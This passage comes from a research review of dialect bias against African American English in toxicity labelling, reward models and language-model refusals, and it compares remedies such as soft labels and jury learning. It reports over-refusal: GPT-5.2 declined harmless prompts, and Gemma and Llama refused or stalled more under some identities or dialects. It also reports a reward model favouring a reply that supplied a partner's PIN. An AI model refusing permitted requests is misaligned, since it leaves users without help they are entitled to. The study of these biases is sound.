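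Mire's team call the scarcity of AAE text a plausible and partial cause. If scarcity is the main cause, the reward models are unfamiliar with AAE rather than trained to penalise it, and relabelling the existing preferences would change little. None of the 17 tests traces a score back to the people who made the choices, so their influence on the scores is an inference. The effect on users is also an inference, because the team did not use the reward models to train a language model.

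Their examples suggest that the effect could go in either direction. One reward model preferred a refusal when a request for a partner's phone PIN was in SAE, but preferred a reply that supplied a number with the AAE version. Another preferred a cautious reply to an SAE request for help with blood test results, but an eager reply to the AAE version. A third model shifted the other way on a question about where to have a sick dog put down, which was worded the same in both versions. It preferred a sympathetic reply that suggested a vet when the replies were in SAE, but a flat refusal when they were in AAE. Only this last example is a step towards over-refusal, and examples chosen for illustration don't show which kind of error is more common.

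### Do models refuse AAE more often?

Aligned models could plausibly refuse requests in AAE too often or too rarely. A model that associates "ass" with abuse might decline a harmless request that contains it. But if developers train models to refuse mainly with examples in standard English, the models may fail to recognise the same requests in AAE and refuse them less often.

An experiment with two languages supports the second possibility. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Prompts about race or ethnicity made up 61.5% of the refusals. The prompts were harmless, so the refusals were unnecessary, and Google's Gemini refused none in either language. However, Swahili is a separate language, and a model may treat AAE more like the standard English it resembles.

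Haq and Saldías compared how dialect and stated identity affect refusals. They asked two models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In three conditions, the user stated a race or nationality. In the others, the user stated neither, and the instruction was in plain SAE, AAE or Singlish. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, so the results come only from Google's Gemma-3-12B, with 2,201 prompts per condition.

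| Condition | Refusals of any kind | Outright refusals |
|---|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 28.9% | 7 |
| User says he is white | 20.7% | 15 |
| User says he is Singaporean | 18.8% | 6 |
| AAE instruction | 5.4% | 3 |
| Plain SAE instruction | 4.5% | 5 |
| Singlish instruction | 0.8% | 2 |

Haq and Saldías emphasise that refusals fell sharply when a dialect replaced a stated identity. But the plain SAE instruction had much the same effect, so most of the fall came from leaving out the identity statement. The AAE instruction produced slightly more refusals than plain SAE (119 against 100). An ordinary test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.19, although a test that matched the answers prompt by prompt could give a different result. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that refusals under the AAE instruction differed from those under plain SAE in either direction,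 and only the Singlish instruction produced clearly fewer.

The paper also describes refusals as falling to near zero in dialect, which does not match the 5.4% rate for AAE. The near-zero figure comes from a statistical model that accounts for some prompts being far more likely to be refused than others. Such a model can predict almost no refusals for a typical prompt even when a small group of often-refused prompts keeps the overall rate at about 5%.

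Of the 1,743 refusals in the table, 1,705 were replies in which Gemma asked for clarification or for the rest of the prompt, which is understandable when the prompt is half a sentence. Haq and Saldías count these replies as refusals because they leave the user without an answer. They also note that the prompts were the same in every condition, so a real need for clarification should not have varied with the user's identity. This is a fair argument about quality of service, but it is weaker evidence about safety training. Outright refusals matter more there, and Gemma gave 3 for AAE and 5 for plain SAE.

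The firmest fairness result comes from prompts that differed in only one word, the user's stated race. Gemma failed to complete 8 percentage points more of the prompts when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. Differences from the plain instruction are harder to attribute to race, because the identity statements also gave the user's gender and job.

The experiment's main weakness as a test of dialect is that it represented AAE with a single synthetic instruction and Singlish with another. The researchers drafted both with a language model's help and checked them against linguistic descriptions. The rest of each prompt was standard Wikipedia prose. Thousands of completions give a precise estimate for the AAE instruction, but they don't show how Gemma would respond to other AAE sentences. That instruction also contained no profanity, so the experiment did not test the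 kind of AAE that toxicity classifiers most often flag.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave three models 2,019 real AAE tweets with SAE rewrites and asked them to rate the content for traits such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of the AAE prompts and 39% of the SAE prompts, but only 11% of prompts that showed both versions of a tweet together. The other two models, from OpenAI and DeepSeek, hardly ever refused.

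A 3-point gap in one of three models is slight. The model also tended to refuse the same tweet repeatedly, so the five queries per tweet add less evidence than they seem to. After further training that taught Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, refusals fell to 5.46% for AAE and 2.85% for SAE. The gap in percentage points barely changed, but the AAE rate was now almost twice the SAE rate.

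Whether these were over-refusals is also debatable. Llama's refusals usually cited concerns about profiling or judging individuals, and declining to rate somebody's stupidity from a tweet is defensible. The AAE was also in text the model was asked to assess, whereas over-refusal concerns users' requests for help written in AAE. A model might handle the two quite differently.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

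None of these refusal experiments used harmless requests that dialect speakers had written. A better test would start with AAE speakers writing requests they might send to a chatbot. Other people who know both varieties would translate each request into SAE, and a separate group would check that the two versions are harmless and mean the same thing. To avoid the problem with altered text, half of the pairs should start from SAE requests that people translate into AAE.

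Some requests should contain expressions such as "his ass", and others should have only AAE grammar. An SAE version with ordinary swearing would show whether a model reacts to profanity in any variety, and an SAE version with typing errors would show whether it reacts to unusual spelling. The test would also need pairs of harmful requests, because a model that refuses AAE requests less often in general might look fair on harmless requests while giving dangerous help.

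For harmless requests, the quantity of interest is

D = P(refusal | AAE) − P(refusal | SAE)

where D is positive if the model over-refuses AAE. AAE speakers who don't know which model wrote the replies should sort them into full answers, requests for clarification, lectures and outright refusals, since Gemma's results depended so heavily on what counted as a refusal. If a model refuses 2% of harmless SAE requests and 4% of harmless AAE requests, researchers would need about 1,140 requests in each variety for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Matched pairs would usually reduce that number.

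A positive D would show over-refusal but not what caused it. To test the whole claim, researchers could repeat the comparison suggested for classifiers by giving two copies of one base model the same safety training, one with the usual majority labels and the other with labels from people who know AAE. A third copy, trained on majority labels from those same people, would separate the effect of majority voting from the effect of who the annotators are. Small open models would be enough for a first attempt. Researchers could train each version several times to check that the difference between versions was larger than the variation between training runs.

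## Ways to change the labels or the vote

Dataset makers can act on a suspected dialect bias before anyone has measured it. They can change what annotators know, choose different annotators, or replace the majority vote with a rule that keeps dissenting answers. Developers who have only a finished dataset can try to correct the labels or stop a classifier from learning the bias. Few researchers have tested any of these remedies on African American English (AAE).

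### Telling annotators about the dialect

The easiest remedy is to run a dialect detector over the texts and show annotators the result. In the priming experiment by Sap and colleagues, this lowered annotators' ratings of whether AAE tweets could offend anyone. Some later descriptions exaggerate the effect. For example, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) write in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that properly primed annotators do not mark such tweets as abusive, but when the experiment asked primed annotators whether the tweets could offend anyone, more than half of their answers were still "maybe" or "yes".

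A notice about dialect could also lower ratings that ought to be high. Annotators who learn that rude words are often harmless in AAE may excuse an insult such as "You be lying to everybody, you a clown". The priming experiment can't rule this out, because it did not separate harmless tweets from toxic ones. The notice will also sometimes be wrong, because Blodgett's detector responds to swearwords and would label some ordinary swearing in standard English as AAE.

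Paid annotators may also give the answer they think the requester wants. Munir and colleagues describe workers who comply rather than give their honest opinion, to avoid losing income. A notice about dialect gives such workers a fairly clear hint about which answer is wanted. A glossary would be more useful than a bare notice, because it would help annotators recognise AAE insults as well as harmless idioms. Somebody who knows AAE would have to write it.

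### Recruiting people who know the variety

Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts, who would understand "his ass" without a notice. In the invented pool from the earlier majority-vote example, replacing a random panel of three with three in-group annotators cut the chance of a toxic label on a harmless AAE tweet from 59% to 10%. The real benefit depends on how differently AAE speakers and non-speakers rate the same tweets, which nobody appears to have measured for toxicity.

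In-group annotators could be recruited to relabel only part of a dataset. Zhou's team counted 8,260 AAE tweets with toxic labels in Founta's data. Three in-group judgements on each would make 24,780, about 5% of the roughly 500,000 judgements that Founta's team collected. Reviewing only those tweets could remove toxic labels but not add them, so to find missed insults, the annotators would also have to read AAE tweets labelled harmless.

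Recruiters must then decide who counts as in-group. Munir and colleagues report that annotation schemes often reduce identity to coarse racial categories. Race is easy to ask about, but many Black Americans don't speak AAE. A better screen would ask how often people use AAE and test whether they understand sentences such as "She bin married". Any such test favours the kind of AAE its author knows, so it could turn away fluent speakers from another region or generation.

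Fluent speakers also disagree with each other, as the Arabic annotators did, so an in-group majority can overrule others in the community, just as a general majority can. For example, a panel of mostly men might understand a sexist joke and still label it non-toxic. Dataset makers would therefore need to use a mixed panel and count missed abuse as well as false alarms.

Recruitment also gives unpleasant work to particular people. Muhumuza and colleagues warn that annotators from targeted communities have to read slurs and threats against themselves, sometimes for little or no pay. At a minimum, they call for fair pay, voluntary participation with clear warnings, mental-health support and care in choosing who speaks for a community. Reviewing possible dialect errors should be milder work than reviewing hate speech, since many of the tweets may be harmless, but recruiters can't promise it will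 be.

Members of Blacksky, an online community built around Black users, vote on new moderation labels through a tool called the People's Assembly (Lauwerends, 2026, *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety*). The labels cover anti-Black harassment, misogynoir (hatred of Black women) and Digital Blackface, in which non-Black people assume a Black identity online or use images of Black people to express themselves.

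These votes concern categories, not individual posts. The named categories cover abuse that Lauwerends believes larger platforms ignore. Lauwerends gives no figures on how accurately moderators apply the labels or how often they flag harmless AAE. Blacksky is evidence that a community can help write its own moderation categories, but not that this reduces over-flagging.

### One tweet, several rules

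In the invented example from the opening section, five annotators judged the tweet "My cousin be late every Sunday, I'm leaving his ass next time". A, C and D found it offensive, but B and E, who speak AAE, did not. Suppose the same five people also judge an AAE tweet containing an insult that only B and E recognise, so B and E find it offensive and the other three do not.

| Rule | Tweet about the cousin | Tweet with the insult |
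|---|---|---|
| Majority of all five | Offensive | Not offensive |
| Soft label | 0.6 offensive | 0.4 offensive |
| AAE speakers' votes count double | 0.43, so not offensive | 0.57, so offensive |
| Offensive if most of either group objects | Offensive | Offensive |

If each AAE speaker's vote has weight *w*, the weighted share of "offensive" votes on the first tweet is 3/(3 + 2*w*), which drops below one half once *w* exceeds 1.5. Weighting gives the right answer on both tweets because the AAE speakers were right about both. If B and E had labeled a real insult inoffensive, the weighted vote would have been wrong too.

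Weighting also needs in-group votes to weight, which most random panels in the earlier pool lacked.

The last rule in the table resembles Oesterling and colleagues' suggestion to flag whatever any group considers harmful. It catches insults that outsiders miss, but it makes over-flagging of dialect worse. In the invented pool, a panel of three AAE speakers flagged a harmless tweet 10% of the time, and a panel of three outsiders flagged it 65% of the time. If the two panels err independently, at least one of them flags the tweet 68% of the time, more often than the outsiders alone, and adding more groups can only raise that figure.

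Requiring both panels to object would cut wrongful flags to about 7%, but more abuse would get through. If each panel independently recognises 90% of insults, they would catch 81% when both must object and 99% when either objection is enough. The "either" rule makes sense for threats against a group whose members are best at recognising the danger, but not for harmless AAE.

### Training on soft labels

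A classifier can learn from the share of votes for each category instead of the winner. If *s<sub>c</sub>* is the share of annotators who chose category *c* and *p<sub>c</sub>* is the classifier's predicted probability, training minimises

−Σ *s<sub>c</sub>* log *p<sub>c</sub>*

which is smallest when the predictions equal the shares. A tweet with a 3–2 split then pulls the prediction towards 0.6 instead of 1.

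In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) compared soft labels with majority labels on hate speech, abusive language, irony and stance (the position a text takes on a controversial topic). They trained two language models on each task. The soft-label versions came closer to the distribution of human answers in all eight comparisons. In seven, they also had a higher macro-F1, the average over categories of a score that penalises both false alarms and misses. The exception was one of the models for abusive language, which scored 61 with majority labels and 49 with soft labels. Muscato and colleagues attribute this to the higher agreement among that dataset's annotators. Similarly, in *What Majority Labels Hide*, soft labels mostly helped on contested comments and hurt on unanimous ones.

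The largest gains from soft labels came against a weak baseline. On hate speech, replacing majority labels with soft labels raised one model's macro-F1 from 48 to 71, but its accuracy only from 91.5% to 92.2%. The majority-label version scored exactly the same as a classifier that calls every post harmless, so it had failed to learn the task. A better-trained majority-label model would have been a harder test.

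Soft labels do not correct a shared misreading. If 56% of the annotator pool misreads an idiom, a well-trained classifier will predict 0.56, and a threshold of 0.5 will wrongly flag the tweet, just as training on majority labels would have. A moderator can still see from the soft label that people disagreed, which may be enough reason to have someone look at the tweet before removing it.

### One output per annotator

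*Dealing with Disagreements* describes a model that separately predicts how each annotator would label a new text, then takes the majority of those predictions. One part of the network processes the text for all annotators, and each annotator has a small output layer trained only on the texts that person labelled.

The researchers tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. Measured against the majority labels, its F1 was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on those labels. More of its flags were correct (59% versus 50%), but it found fewer of the hateful posts (60% versus 69%).

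The two models gave different answers on 1,945 posts. In 58% of these, only the standard model flagged a post that the majority considered harmless, and most such posts contained slurs, names of social groups or similar words. This is promising for AAE, where such words often cause wrongful flags. In another 22%, the new model missed a post that the majority considered hateful. Raising the standard model's threshold would also have led to fewer false alarms and more misses, but the new model's higher F1 suggests that it did somewhat better than a threshold change would have. On six emotion-detection tasks, the two approaches performed about equally well.

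The variation among the separate predictions is also a good measure of uncertainty. It was greatest on posts where the real annotators had disagreed, so a platform could send posts with widely varying predictions to human moderators. Training took about 22 minutes, compared with 20 for the standard model.

Modelling each annotator would be harder in datasets with thousands of annotators, many of whom labelled too few texts. The researchers suggest grouping people who tend to agree, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) develops this idea. These groups might separate AAE speakers from others without anyone asking about dialect, but they might just as easily separate strict annotators from lenient ones.

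For dialect bias, the main weakness is the final vote. If two of the 18 annotators speak AAE, the model may predict their answers perfectly, but the other 16 can still outvote them. The researchers also say that a developer who wants better scores against majority labels could misuse the method by dropping the outputs that disagree most with the majority, which would make minority views count for even less.

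### Jury learning

Jury learning lets the user of a model decide whose predicted votes count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) developed the method with a dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

1. A model learns to predict individual ratings from the comment's text, the annotator's identity and the groups the annotator belongs to.
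2. The user describes a jury of twelve, for example six Black women and six people of any background.
3. The software randomly picks annotators from the dataset who fit the description.
4. The model predicts how each of the twelve would rate a new comment, and the software averages the predictions.
5. The software repeats the draw many times (100 in the evaluation) and takes the median of the averages.
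6. If the median is at least 1 ("slightly toxic"), the comment counts as toxic.

The model predicts jurors' ratings without their reading the new comment, so a jury can include people whom a random panel would probably lack, provided that the model predicts their ratings well. Jury learning's average error on individual ratings was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The standard classifier's average error was larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for white annotators (0.87), while jury learning's was similar for both (0.65 and 0.60). These figures measure only the size of the errors, so they don't show whether Black annotators found the comments more or less toxic than the standard classifier did.

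Gordon's team then asked online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of them. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's annotators would have supplied. On average, 13.6% of classifications changed between toxic and non-toxic. Two random annotators disagreed 46% of the time about comments whose classification changed, compared with 37% for the rest.

It is unclear how much of the 14% came from the choice of jurors. The jury model was compared with a standard classifier, so the type of model changed too, and the new type also predicted average ratings more accurately. Testing a jury with the same make-up as the dataset would have separated the two effects. The 14% also doesn't show whether more or fewer comments were labelled toxic. Six of the moderators expected their juries to rate more comments as toxic, but AAE speakers are already over-flagged and need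 fewer of their comments rated that way.

A user who wants AAE speakers on the jury can't select them directly, because the dataset records race, gender, politics and other traits but not dialect. Most annotators also rated only about 20 comments. If none of the comments a juror rated was in AAE, the model has to estimate that juror's reaction to AAE from the ratings of similar annotators.

Letting users choose the jurors is the method's strength, but it is also the best argument against it, because a user who picks racist jurors gets a racist classifier. Gordon and colleagues also worry that a platform could blame the jury for its own decisions, and that attackers could recover private information about annotators. They propose that organisations publish the make-up of their juries so that others can object.

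### Modelling groups instead of people

*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) reduces the privacy problem by modelling groups. Its multi-task model (one network trained for several related predictions) needs only the annotator's demographic group and the group a text is about. The model has one output for each annotator group and one for each target group, and adds the two relevant outputs to make a prediction. With eight annotator groups and eight target groups, it needs 16 outputs instead of the 64 required for a separate output per pairing. The user can then set how much each group's view counts.

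Gupta and colleagues report better predictions for individual groups on two toxicity datasets. But their model, like the one by Fleisig's team, starts from the group a text targets, so it would do little for harmless AAE. A developer could replace the target group with the text's dialect and record whether annotators speak AAE. The model could then learn how AAE speakers judge AAE, if enough of them had labelled AAE texts.

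### A test on disputed posts

Muhumuza and colleagues compared three of these approaches on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The team trained one model on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. For the third model, they averaged the predictions from these outputs.

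| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Difference in points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Average confidence when wrong about hateful versus offensive | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The per-annotator model was the least accurate on disputed posts but the least overconfident. Muhumuza's team conclude that no change to the training can repair the labels and that dataset makers should collect them differently, for example on a harm scale from 1 to 5.

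However, the team measured accuracy against the majority labels. A model that sided with two outvoted AAE speakers would count as wrong, even if they were the only people who understood the post. Much of the difference may also be arithmetic. Suppose that there are two categories and that a share *p* of all possible annotators would call a post toxic. Among posts on which three random annotators split 2–1, the majority label is "toxic" with probability

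3*p*²(1 − *p*) / [3*p*²(1 − *p*) + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²] = *p*

Among unanimous posts, the probability of a "toxic" label is *p*³/[*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³]. If *p* is 0.7, a model that always answers "toxic" will be right on 93% of the unanimous posts and 70% of the disputed ones, a difference of 23 points. HateXplain has three categories and its posts vary, so this does not explain the exact results, but it does mean that even a perfect model of the annotators would do much worse on disputed posts.

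The team also checked whether annotators disagreed because they read carelessly. Annotators had highlighted the words behind their choices. In 73% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or only offensive, the highlighted words overlapped substantially. This overlap is evidence against carelessness but not against misunderstanding, since two people can highlight the same word when only one of them knows what it means. In about 43% of the disputed posts, annotators disagreed only over hateful versus offensive, whereas the question for AAE is usually whether a tweet is harmful at all.

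### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

If the labels can't change, developers can try to stop a classifier from using dialect. Xia and colleagues did this with adversarial training. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, from which one network predicts toxicity and another, the adversary, predicts whether the tweet is in AAE. After ordinary training, the adversary learns to recognise AAE from the numbers. The encoder and the toxicity network then train to minimise

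α · (error on toxicity) + (1 − α) · (distance of the adversary's answer from 0.5)

with α set to 0.05. The adversary and the other two networks take turns, and the encoder gradually learns to produce numbers that reveal less about dialect.

On Founta's data, the rate at which the classifier wrongly marked AAE tweets as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while accuracy fell by only about one point. On Davidson's data, the rate of wrong "offensive" labels rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set toxic, and Xia and colleagues suspect that the remaining 49 were too few for a fair test. But the same classifier did slightly worse on 20,000 AAE tweets that the team assumed were harmless (24.3% against 23.7%), so the small test set can't be the whole explanation. If nearly every AAE example in the training data has a toxic label, the classifier has few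 harmless ones to learn from.

Even when it works, adversarial training may remove the wrong information. A classifier needs dialect information to recognise "his ass" as harmless in AAE. Without it, the classifier must treat the word as it would in SAE, as an uninformed annotator does. Adversarial training can stop "finna" from raising a score, but it can't provide the meaning of an idiom. In practice, much of the dialect information remained. The adversary's accuracy at predicting dialect fell by at most about ten points before the toxicity predictions collapsed.

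### Filtering or correcting finished labels

Zhou and colleagues compared several other methods on Founta's data. In debiased training, a second model learns to predict toxicity from dialect alone, which encourages the main model to rely on other features. Filtering keeps only part of the training data, such as the third of the tweets whose labels were hardest for a classifier to learn. For relabelling, the team used the GPT-3 translations described earlier to change 954 toxic labels on AAE tweets.

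| Training method | AAE tweets labelled harmless but flagged | Gap in flagging between African American and white authors |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Random third of the tweets | 16.7% | 5.0 points |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| Easiest third | 19.5% | 7.8 points |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

Keeping the hardest third reduced wrongful flags on AAE but left the gap between authors almost unchanged. Relabelling did best on both measures, but the evidence on authors is limited. If African American participants wrote about 9% of the 12,000 tweets in that test, matching their share of the survey, relabelling removed only about 22 flags from their tweets.

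Debiasing against swearwords had a larger effect but also lowered accuracy more. It cut the rate of wrongful flags on harmless tweets with swearwords from 65% to 44%, while overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. Part of that drop may not reflect real errors, because the test labels probably contain the same bias against swearing. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) instead adjusted the influence of training examples, which Zhou and colleagues say had some effect on racial bias.

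### The case for keeping majority votes

Majority voting works with three answers per text, even if each annotator labels only a few texts, and it requires no information about who the annotators are. Jury learning and group models need personal details about annotators, and a model with a separate output for each annotator needs many labels from each person. A small team working on a rarely written dialect may have neither kind of data.

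A simple majority vote also limits the damage that one careless annotator can do. Suppose four of five annotators are right 90% of the time and the fifth clicks at random. The majority will still be right 97% of the time. If the fifth annotator is the panel's only AAE speaker and a weighted rule gives that person three votes, the result will be right only 83% of the time. Weighting in-group votes is therefore risky unless there are several in-group annotators and someone checks their work.

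The third argument is that a platform has to either remove a post or leave it up, and users deserve to know the standard. If each forum chose its own jury, the same sentence could be acceptable in one forum and forbidden in another. Munir and colleagues, who criticise majority voting, recognise standard rules and consistency as one conception of justice but give more weight to removing actual injustices.

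Majority labels are less consistent than this argument suggests. *Dealing with Disagreements* points out that two texts with the same contested phrase can receive opposite labels because different people voted on them. In the invented pool, two identical harmless AAE tweets, each judged by a random panel of three, would get different labels 48% of the time. A written rule on reclaimed words and idioms such as "his ass" would be more consistent, and annotators could still apply it by majority vote.

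None of these arguments requires a random panel. Three AAE speakers can settle a label by majority just as three people who don't know the dialect can. Dataset makers who recruited AAE speakers would keep most of the advantages of majority voting but would have to pay for the recruitment. If they also published the individual votes, others could check the result or count the votes differently.
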